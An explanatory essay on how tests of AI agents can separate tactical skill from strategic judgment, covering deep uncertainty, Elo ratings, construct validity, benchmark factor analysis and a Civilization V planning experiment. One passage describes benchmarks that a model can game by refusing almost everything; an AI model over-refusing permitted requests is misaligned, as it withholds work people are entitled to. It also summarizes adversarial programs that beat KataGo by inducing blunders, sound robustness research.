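# Telling tactical skill from strategic judgment in tests of AI capability

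## Tactics, strategy and deep uncertainty

In chess, tactics and strategy are separate skills. Finding a forced mate in five is a tactical problem because the player can work through every reply and see that each one loses. Strategy is needed when the player cannot calculate every outcome. A player who uses two moves to keep a pawn chain intact cannot list all the positions that will follow, but does so because a sound pawn structure tends to help in many of the positions that could arise.

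The same division exists in business, war and scientific research, and it has become a practical problem in testing AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that takes actions over many steps, for instance by running code or playing a game. Researchers rate agents with strategy games, planning puzzles, simulated companies and long professional tasks, and often report a single score, which may reflect good moves, a good choice of direction, or both. An agent that is good only at making moves can be a fine assistant to someone who has already chosen a direction, but it is poor at helping someone choose one. Developers and governments also base safeguards on what agents can do, so it matters to them which ability a test has measured.

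### Four features that separate the two

Tactical skill is finding good moves towards a given aim when results come soon enough to calculate or check. Strategic judgment is choosing aims, committing resources and revising direction when results come late and nobody understands the situation well. The two differ in how late feedback comes, who sets the aim, how hard a choice is to reverse, and whether the decider knows how the situation works, including what causes what. Each of these can vary independently of the others.

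| Decision | When feedback comes | Who sets the aim | How hard to reverse | Does the decider know the right model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced mate in five | At once, by calculation | The rules of chess | Impossible, but the outcome is certain | Yes |
| Pawn structure | Many moves later | The rules of chess | Very hard: pawns never move backwards | The rules, yes; the consequences, roughly |
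| Ten hours of small software repairs, each with its own test | Within minutes | The client | Easy: restore the old version | Near enough |
| One-minute choice of a research field | After years | The researcher | Costly | No |

Only the choice of research field is strategic by every criterion. The pawn structure is a mixed case, because the player commits to it early and learns only later whether it worked, but always knows what counts as winning.

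Task length is not on the list. A task can run for ten hours without requiring any choice of direction, though long tasks often do contain such choices, which is why people take length for a sign of strategy. The word "horizon" adds to the confusion because it can mean either how long a task runs or how long passes between a decision and its consequences. The software repairs are long but tactical, since they run for ten hours while the consequences of each decision appear within minutes. Choosing a field is strategic even though it takes only a minute, because its consequences take years to appear.

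### How strategy scholars draw the line

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, the management scholars Allen and McDonald (2026) define strategic decisions by their uncertainty, complexity, irreversible moves over several periods, and delayed or noisy feedback. They found that chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II involve complexity and irreversible commitments over many moves, but only partly involve delayed or noisy feedback, and involve no real uncertainty or novelty. Complexity is the doubtful item on their list, since a forced mate can be very complex and still be solved by calculation, because the player knows the rules and can check the answer. Allen and McDonald also tested language models on a business simulation, Back Bay Battery, where they distinguish tactical missteps such as bad pricing from strategic errors such as spreading research money too thinly.

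*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) gives a rival definition, in which a decision is strategic when it depends on other decisions made at the same time, on the decisions of other actors, and on earlier or later decisions. This is better than calling a decision strategic because it seems important, but it does not separate calculation from judgment, because the moves of a mating attack in chess also depend on one another and on the opponent. Interdependence does help explain why strategic choices are so hard to undo. For example, a company that has hired, built and borrowed around one product cannot drop it without also undoing those other decisions.

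Labels are a poor guide to whether a decision is strategic. The *Special Issue Introduction* by Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018) describes a classification by the management researchers Lovallo and Sibony that includes "hyped" decisions, which people call strategic although they are not, and "hidden" ones, which are strategic although nobody calls them so. Hiring, for example, is routine in one firm but strategic in another where the choice is hard to reverse and rivals will respond to it. Similarly, a game sold as a strategy game may not test strategic judgment.

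*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, defines strategy as a purposive process of selecting actions to bring about a desired future. According to the essay, organisations will let AI take strategic decisions when they can score decisions credibly and repeatedly, contain or reverse errors, state what "good" means, and hold somebody accountable. Apart from accountability, these conditions come close to describing tactical work. The essay predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is most measurable, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Test designers also have reason to favour measurable decisions, since those with quick feedback and a stated aim are much easier to score.

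### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knowing the right model is a matter of degree. The economist Frank Knight introduced the first widely used terms for this in 1921. He used "risk" for the part of the unknown that one can calculate, by multiplying the probability of an event by the loss it would bring, and "uncertainty" for the rest, where nobody has reliable odds.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) divides uncertainty more finely, into four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the first level, the past is a good enough guide to the future, as with mail delivery. At the second, probabilities can be estimated, as when a shopper judges which supermarket queue is likely to move fastest. At the third, there are a few plausible futures but no probabilities for them, as when a driver keeps an umbrella in the car in case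 it rains. The fourth level is deep uncertainty, where decision-makers face a great many plausible futures or know only that they do not know.

The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research institute RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right models of the world, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Chess does not involve deep uncertainty, because its rules are fixed and its results are agreed.

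Marchau and colleagues recount that most forecasts of the Channel Tunnel's passenger traffic left out the rise of low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the error was in the model, and by then the decision to build could not be reversed.

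People disagree about whether to use probabilities at all in such cases. In climate policy, many researchers hold that the science does not support reliable odds for future climate states. Others reply that if experts don't give odds, people who know less will supply their own. That is a good reason for experts to state their guesses openly, but not a reason to rely on those guesses alone.

### Choosing a plan without a forecast

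Lempert and colleagues proposed a way to choose under these conditions, which they call robust decision-making. Ordinary decision analysis seeks the optimal plan, the one that does best on a fixed set of assumptions. A robust plan is one that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. The yardstick is regret: take the result of the best available plan in a given future, and subtract the result of the plan actually chosen. (The same kind of subtraction, applied to a test score, can divide a loss between a poor plan and poor execution.)

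Suppose a manufacturer must choose between a large plant built for its present product and a smaller one that can switch to other products. Each cell gives the profit, with the regret in brackets. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Demand grows | Demand holds | Demand collapses | Average profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 90 (0) | 80 (0) | 10 (40) | 60 | 40 |
| Flexible plant | 60 (30) | 55 (25) | 50 (0) | 55 | 30 |

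The large plant has the better average, 60 against 55, but the worse worst-case regret. The average depends on the weights, and here each future gets a one-in-three chance only because there is no better estimate. If the chance of collapse is above about 41 per cent, and the other two futures share the remainder equally, the flexible plant has the better average too. The averages therefore tell very little to a manufacturer who cannot say whether that chance is 30 or 50 per cent. Lempert and colleagues also measure regret as a share of the best attainable result. The contrast is sharper on this measure, with the large plant forgoing 80 per cent at worst and the flexible plant a third.

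RAND's robust decision-making method borrows partly from an older rule by the statistician L. J. Savage, which is to pick the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Savage's rule can give absurd weight to a remote catastrophe, and a participant can manipulate it by lying about how seriously he takes a particular future. In the RAND method, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, scores each plan by the values of the different parties, and searches for futures in which a favoured plan fails. Analysts then repair the plan or knowingly accept the weakness. The plans that survive are often adaptive. For example, a firm might try a product in one town before deciding on national distribution, which gives it earlier feedback and an easier retreat.

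The method does not suit an entrepreneur who would rather risk ruin than miss a fortune, because it looks for a plan that is tolerable in every scenario. Marchau and colleagues point out that the method is not worth the expense when good probabilities are available or when there are few options to choose from.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Practice improves such choices only under certain conditions. In 2001 Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate and links outcomes to the actions that caused them, from wicked ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) introduces the distinction with the case of an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were plain. He felt his patients'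 tongues before predicting the disease, and he was always right because his hands were carrying it from one patient to the next.

The 2015 paper makes the idea more exact by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which he applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In the paper's running example, a personnel manager hires by test score. He never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, so his experience cannot show him whether the test works for low scorers. If those he hires also get the best mentors, their success will make the test look more accurate than it is. Kindness is a matter of degree and does not guarantee accuracy, since with enough noise, predictions can be worse in a kind environment than in a wicked one. A changing environment can still be kind if the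 learner can infer the pattern of change, as with the seasons.

Chess is a "kind" learning environment because the rules are the same in every game and every game has a result. Allen and McDonald attribute the success of earlier AI systems at chess, Go and StarCraft II to training on millions of games with well-defined outcomes. A company cannot enter the same market a million times. Strategic judgment mostly has to be learned in "wicked" environments, where feedback comes late and failed ventures are no longer visible.

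AI testers face the same difficulty as the personnel manager. They observe an agent in a test and predict how it will perform in real work. If the test supplies an aim and quick feedback and the work supplies neither, a high score may be accurate and still not show how well the agent will do without them.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and Elo ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and whatever scores the result a grader. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent receives a bug report for real software and passes only if its fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Graders can misjudge results, as when Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole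 in the airline's policy that served the customer better. An agent's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A harness that repeats the long-term plan to the model at every step may therefore raise a score that readers credit to the model's own judgment.

Where agents play one another, researchers often report an Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. Elo ratings measure relative strength, and the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A common formula for player A's expected score against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)). The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives nearly the same values, with 0.76 for the higher-rated player at a gap of 200 points and 0.92 at 400. After each game,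 a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. An established player below 2400 who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains about 15 points.

The rating scale needs maintenance. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments in which results did not follow the official table, and in March 2024 the federation compressed its ratings to bring results and table into line. Even a well-maintained rating measures only results, so a player who calculates brilliantly from bad positions can have the same rating as one who calculates modestly from good ones.

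## Can the two abilities be told apart in principle?

A total score, like an Elo rating, records only the result. When an agent both chooses the plan and carries it out, a tester cannot tell from the score whether the plan or its execution went wrong. Simple algebra shows what information the total leaves out and what a tester would have to observe to recover it.

### Splitting a loss between plan and execution

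Let J(s, e) be the expected result when executor e carries out plan s. Luck affects any single run, so J is an average over many. A plan here includes its rules for changing course, which means that a strategist who revises direction halfway through is still following one plan. Let s* and e* be the plan and the executor that together give the best available result. An agent with plan s and executor e then loses J(s*, e*) − J(s, e). Adding and subtracting J(s, e*), the result when the best executor carries out the agent's own plan, divides that loss into two parts:

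J(s*, e*) − J(s, e) = [J(s*, e*) − J(s, e*)] + [J(s, e*) − J(s, e)]

The first bracket is the strategic shortfall, the result lost because the plan was worse than the best available one. Both of its terms have the same executor, so only the plan can account for the difference. The second bracket is the execution shortfall, where the plan stays the same and only the executor changes. The equation is true for any values, but it is hard to apply because an ordinary test yields only J(s, e), and the split depends on J(s, e*), which nobody has observed.

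Suppose a test gives these results (the figures are invented):

| | Good execution | Weak execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Good plan** | 100 | 60 |
| **Weak plan** | 70 | 50 |

An agent that plans badly but executes well scores 70, while one with the opposite strengths scores 60. A leaderboard would rank the worse strategist first. Going by that ranking, a company that has capable staff and wants an agent only for strategic advice would pick the wrong one and get 70 instead of 100.

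The agent that is weak at both loses 50 points, which can be divided between plan and execution in two ways. Correcting execution first raises the score from 50 to 70, and correcting the plan then adds another 30. Correcting the plan first raises the score only from 50 to 60, which leaves 40 points for execution. The plan's share of the loss is therefore 30 or 10, depending on the order, and both figures are valid. They differ because a better plan raises the score more when the agent can execute it well. The equation above uses the 30 because it measures plans with the best executor, so anyone who reports a strategic shortfall should name the executor. Averaging the two orders, which is only a convention, gives 20 for the plan and 30 for execution.

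If plan and execution contributed independently, the order would not matter, and the agent weak in both would score 100 − 30 − 40 = 30. In real tasks they will rarely be independent, and which plan is best can depend on who carries it out. A chess player who often miscalculates should avoid the sharp positions that a strong calculator should seek.

Score gains over time are just as ambiguous. If a new version of the doubly weak agent scores 70, it may have improved only its execution. Developers who want a higher total also have a reason to work on execution first, since better execution alone adds 20 points and a better plan alone adds 10. To find out which ability changed, a tester has to fill in the other cells of the table, for instance with a crossed design that gives the same plans to different executors.

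### Convergent and discriminant validity

The table works only if somebody can tell a good plan from a weak one. Usually, though, a tester has only scores that are meant to reflect planning, and needs a way to check that they do. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as honesty, which nobody can observe directly.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives the classic answer. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with quite different measures of the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less well with measures of other traits. Both are necessary because every score mixes the trait with the method of measurement. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

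One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy and honesty, then took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated with each other at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated with the test scores for courtesy at only 0.13. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) The results depended more on how a trait was measured than on which trait it was.

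A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence alongside one of general mental alertness. As Campbell and Fiske arrange the data, three parts of the social test had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and each had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.48 with the alertness test of the same format. These results did not establish that the social test measured anything distinct from mental alertness.

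A test of strategic judgment would have to pass the same check. Strategy scores from a war game should correlate more strongly with strategy scores from a simulated company than with tactics scores from the same war game. If they don't, the war game's strategy score may reflect only how well the agent plays that game.

Few AI benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks. About 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61 per cent described what they measured as a composite of several abilities, and only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers advise benchmark designers to measure each component separately. One of their examples of a composite is "agentic capabilities", which long tasks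 and business simulations are supposed to test.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in about the same order as knowledge benchmarks, so the two labels did not distinguish separate abilities. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. One BBQ item describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or careless reading. Similarly, an agent in a simulated company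 can go bankrupt because it chose the wrong market or because it miscalculated.

Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, so their results do not apply directly to agents that work for hours. But the results include an encouraging case, in which a test built to separate two things that a single score had mixed succeeded. Some benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and a model can do well on them by refusing almost everything. Designers therefore built separate benchmarks of over-refusal, which use harmless requests. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, and Desai and colleagues found that a single underlying trait poorly predicted the answers to both.

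### Is strategy only deeper calculation?

Testing tactical skill and strategic judgment separately would be pointless if they were a single ability. If chess players need strategy only because they cannot calculate everything, a player with unlimited computing power would not need it. On this view, strategic judgment is a substitute for calculation that faster machines will make unnecessary.

In chess and Go, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every position has a definite value under perfect play. In principle, a machine could therefore choose every move by calculation alone. No machine can do this in practice, since Go alone has about 10^172 possible positions. Every strong program must judge positions that it cannot play out to the end, and programs differ in where that judgment comes from.

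IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second. It scored the position at the end of each line of play with a formula its engineers had built with grandmasters' help. The formula covered thousands of features, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king. The match showed that an enormous amount of calculation can make up for fairly crude judgment. But Deep Blue still relied on judgment that people had built into the formula, so the match did not show that calculation can work without any.

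Playing chess or Go well takes more than looking far ahead. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from the rules and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. The Go program KataGo learns in a similar way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo's network was competitive with top professionals even with its search switched off, when it picks moves without looking ahead.

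Someone who thinks strategy is only calculation can reply that KataGo's judgment is calculation done earlier and stored. During training, its network learns to imitate the moves that a search would select and to predict which side will win. The reply is convincing for board games, but this training needs a huge number of finished games under the same rules, and a company entering a new market has no comparable record to learn from.

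DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) played StarCraft II, in which players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. When an early version beat professionals, critics objected that it won battles with bursts of commands faster than any person could give, which would be an advantage in execution. DeepMind then limited how often the program could act and restricted it to a camera view like a human player's. The new version still ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. With execution closer to the human level, more of the result depended on what the program built and when it attacked. Some of its advantage may still have been in execution, because the cap limited the number of commands but not their precision.

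In StarCraft II, as in rock-paper-scissors, one strategy can beat a second and lose to a third, so a program that plays only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar, which had first learned from human games, against a league of opponents that included its own past versions and programs trained to find its weaknesses. The result shows that a program can learn to commit resources with incomplete information if it can repeat the same contest an enormous number of times, but not that it can do so in a situation nobody has met before.

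Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. A planning module predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a separate language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen later games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but was limited in persuasion and deception, which its win count alone would not show. This supports the idea that one system can have separable strengths, but it does not cleanly separate strategy from tactics, because the planning module chose both the general direction and every individual move.

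The best evidence for the calculation view may come from Diplodocus, a related program for a version of Diplomacy without messages. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes its play in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people consider vital and pushed into ground that was easier to defend. Zijlstra used to put his home centres first when under attack, but he now does much the same as Diplodocus and heads for Scandinavia or Iberia. This change of direction came from a program, though Diplomacy has a fixed map and a fixed way to win, and the program could practise as often as its developers liked.

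Go provides the clearest warning against inferring ability from results. Wang and colleagues trained programs that won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. These programs lose to amateurs, although the Elo formula would put a player with a 97 per cent score about 600 points above KataGo. They win by leading KataGo into blunders. In the most effective attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring of its stones, a danger that people can easily learn to see. Extra calculation helped KataGo only partly, and the attack still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

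Attempts to repair the weakness have had little success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games, after training with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. The defeats show that a program with a superb record against ordinary opponents can still have a basic gap, and that searching further may not close it. They do not show that Go programs lack strategy, since whether a group of stones is about to be captured is a tactical question.

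All of these games have fixed rules and a stated aim, and are easy to practice. Under those conditions, much of what players call strategy can be reduced to calculation, either during the game or in training. A search needs a list of possible moves, a model of what follows from each, and a way to value the results. The argument does not carry over to deep uncertainty, because there people lack these things or disagree about them. A search also cannot choose its own ultimate aim, because it needs one to rank outcomes.

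### Does one general factor make a separate measure unnecessary?

A different reason for doubt is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. If a single ability accounts for nearly all the scores, a costly test of strategic judgment would rank models much as existing tests do.

The evidence comes largely from factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and treats the remaining variation as specific to each benchmark or as noise. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares the models to people sitting an exam and the tasks to its questions, but stresses that the similarity is mathematical and implies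 nothing about how models think. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation.

Both methods find one large dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) puts the figure at 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

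The research group Epoch AI has built a single scale on this regularity. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI calculates a model's expected score on any of them as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two benchmarks in the index, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML, both have a difficulty of about 145. Between capability 140 and capability 150, the expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

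Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162, with a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 166. Epoch AI has found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

The formula gives each model only one capability, so it cannot describe a model that is strong in tactics and weak in strategy. Such a model gets a middling number, as the lopsided agents in the invented table did. The formula's good fit is still evidence that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, though the link is looser than readers may infer from a single number. According to Epoch AI, the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. If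 scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two typical benchmarks rank nearly one pair of models in four in opposite orders.

Abilities can also rise together without being the same. Among children aged four to fourteen, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release date has a similar effect among AI models. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will be highly correlated across models with a wide range of release dates, since a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost anything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the leading component's share of the variation fell only from 90 to 77 per cent, so release dates do not fully explain the correlation.

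Model size is another common cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. When Kearns used a statistical model that accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The abilities identified by the statistical model also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method that forecasts new scores from the principal components of existing ones.

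Finding a real general factor would not explain why it exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. One deep ability may improve everything at once, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities together because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. In this analysis, the first component accounts for only about half the variation. The second, of borderline significance, is high for several Claude models, which do well at agentic tasks and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the many-abilities explanation, since it matches where Anthropic is thought to have put its effort.

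Factor analysis also cannot find an ability that no benchmark in the table tests. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, programming exercises, general knowledge and advanced science questions. All of them have a stated aim and an answer that a grader can check at once, so by the definitions used here they test tactical skill. A dominant factor among them shows that several kinds of tactical skill correlate, but it is not evidence about strategic judgment. The number of factors varies with the models and tests that researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for profiling AI abilities, cites studies that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the disagreement partly to the changing population of models.

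Krakauer's evidence that models are becoming more specialised is weaker than it looks. The leading component's share falls from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent in the latest period, but that period includes only four models. Krakauer also removed the general component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of that result is arithmetic, because removing a component to which five benchmarks contribute almost equally produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if the benchmarks have no deeper structure.

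The general index may well be enough for someone who wants the best all-round model available today. A separate measure of strategic judgment is worth having only if it predicts something the index misses, such as how a venture fares after two years. Whether it does is still an open question, and researchers cannot answer it from correlations among existing models. Suppose the only agents in the invented table were the one weak at both abilities and the one good at both. Planning and execution would then correlate perfectly, although the other two combinations would still be possible. A developer could even create one of them by training an agent only on tasks with quick, checkable rewards, which might improve its execution but leave its planning unchanged. To see the missing combinations, researchers have to change the plan and keep the executor fixed, as some have done with the strategy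 game Civilization V.

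## Experiments that separate the plan from its execution

In the computer game Civilization V, each player leads a people from its first city to the space age, researching technologies, adopting social policies, negotiating and fighting over several hundred turns. Players can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. An early decision to aim for a science victory proves right or wrong only after thousands of small moves, which language models have been bad at. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, cite earlier work in which agents that controlled every unit made little progress in full games. When such an agent fails, the loss doesn't show whether its plans were good. Chen and colleagues therefore left the small moves to a program and had language models do only the planning.

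### One executor for every strategist

The experiment uses Vox Populi, a modification of Civilization V whose volunteer developers have worked on its computer players for more than a decade. These players have a strategic layer, which follows hand-written rules, and a tactical layer, which moves the units and runs the cities. Chen and colleagues replaced the strategic layer with a language model and kept the tactical layer, so the model never moves a unit itself. Every turn, the model reads a written report on the game and chooses which victory to aim for, what to research and which policy to adopt. It also sets its attitude to each rival, and it can adjust 34 numerical weights that steer the tactical layer, including one for how readily the program sacrifices units in an attack and another for how strongly it favors settling new cities.

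Since every strategist has the same executor, a lasting difference in results should come from the plans. The baseline is the game's own rule-based strategist, because nobody knows the best available plan in Civilization V. Without that plan, the comparison can't measure the strategic shortfall, and a model that matches this baseline could still be far from the best possible play.

The experiment also includes a nearly random strategist, which picks technologies and policies at random and resets every weight to its baseline value each turn. This tests whether plans affect the results at all. If the tactical layer were so strong, or so weak, that plans made no difference, every language model would perform as well as the rules and wrongly look like a competent strategist.

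Chen and colleagues ran 307 eight-player games with seven models. Anyone can download six of them (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5), and the seventh is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rule-based strategist took two or four of the seats in each of these games. In another 50 games the random strategist played against the rule-based one, and in 194 the rule-based strategist played only against copies of itself.

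### Estimating who is ahead

An eight-player game has only one winner, so counting wins gives little information about the other seven players. More games would have helped, but the 307 played had already cost about $10,500 in model fees. Chen and colleagues instead trained statistical models to estimate every player's probability of winning at every turn from 23 features of the position, such as a player's share of all cities, its votes in the world congress and the number of technologies by which it trails the leader. They averaged each player's probabilities over the game, giving more weight to later turns, and corrected for the advantages of particular civilisations. They then calculated ratings from these standings with a Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo system and estimates players' strength from who ranked above whom.

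The ratings depend on the accuracy of the estimated win probabilities behind them. On games it had not seen in training, the chosen estimator gave an eventual winner a higher probability than an eventual loser about 87 per cent of the time. The game's displayed score ranked the winner higher 83 per cent of the time, but it predicted well only for conquest victories, because players who win in other ways often do not lead on score. The features that mattered most to the estimator were plausible, such as lagging behind in technology. Seven estimators ranked the strategists in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

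Chen and colleagues count this agreement as convergent validity, but it is a weak form. Campbell and Fiske wanted agreement between quite different measures, and most of these estimators were trained on much the same features of the same games, so they could share the same errors. War is one possible source of error. The chosen estimator uses data from one turn at a time and makes little use of military information, even in games that end in conquest, so it may miss a campaign that is gaining momentum.

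Scoring strategy turn by turn is generally difficult because the estimator can give early feedback only on investments whose value it has learned to recognise. In 146 of the 551 games, the winner did not have the best average standing. When Chen and colleagues corrected the standings in those games to put the winner first, the order of the strategists barely changed.

### Level with the rules

No language model was consistently better than the rule-based strategist, which is rated 1500. Four scored close enough to it that the difference could be chance. Three of them are in the table, and the fourth, MiniMax M2.5, scored 1491 with briefings.

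| Strategist | Rating with the full report | Rating with briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |
| Rule-based strategist | 1500 | – |
| Random strategist | 1339 | – |

The rule-based strategist is rated 161 points above the random one, which gives it an expected score of about 0.72 on the usual 400-point scale. This is its chance of finishing ahead of the random strategist in a game, which is much higher than its chance of beating all seven opponents.

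So plans matter with this executor, although a player that picks its technologies and policies at random still comes out ahead of the rules 28 per cent of the time. A competent tactical layer evidently makes up for a good deal of bad planning. Kimi K2.5 closes 60 per cent of the gap between random choices and the rules without briefings, and all of it with them. It is not known how much better than the rules a planner could do.

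Two versions of the test differed in how information reached the strategist. In one, the strategist read the full report. In the other, GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, condensed the details of cities, armies and recent events into short briefings, and the strategist could tell it what to concentrate on. With briefings, Kimi K2.5 gained 67 points and Qwen 3.5 gained 75, while Sonnet 4.5 lost 99. These effects are large for a change of harness, equal to between 40 and 60 per cent of the gap between random and rule-based play.

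The loss for Sonnet 4.5 is the least certain of the three. It was the most expensive model, so Chen and colleagues could afford only 28 games with it, and some ratings in the study took 50 to 60 games to settle. Qwen 3.5's rating with the full report, for example, started near 1550 before falling to 1421. The two versions of Sonnet 4.5 also played in the same 28 games, and both usually pursued a science victory, which lowered each other's chances. If the loss is real, one possible explanation is that a summary helps models that struggle with detail but omits information that other models can use.

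All seven models are old by December 2026 standards. Anthropic alone has since released several more, including Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, though the method would work just as well on newer models.

### When the models changed course

Chen and colleagues could also study the plans themselves, because the strategist's decisions were recorded separately from the unit moves. Most language models changed their target victory between two and six times a game, compared with 19.6 times when rules chose the target. Most of the models' changes came when their estimated chance of winning was below one in eight, the average in an eight-player game. Chen and colleagues call this pattern reactive, but leave open whether it reflects a lack of initiative or a willingness to persist.

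The one-in-eight line may make the models look more reactive than they are. If the leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the other seven players average about 7 per cent each. Once a game has a clear leader, most players are below the line, and a strategist who changed plans at random moments would usually do so while below it. A player who is winning also has less reason to change. Plans changed constantly under the rules and seldom under the best models, yet the results were about equal, so neither habit is clearly better.

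The evidence is stronger that each model has its own strategic habits. Chen and colleagues recorded how often each strategist switched from pursuing one particular victory to pursuing another. A model's pattern of switches when it received the full report correlated at 0.76 with its pattern when it received briefings, while the patterns of different models correlated at only 0.07. Campbell and Fiske recommended this kind of comparison, and the result suggests that the habits come from the model rather than the harness.

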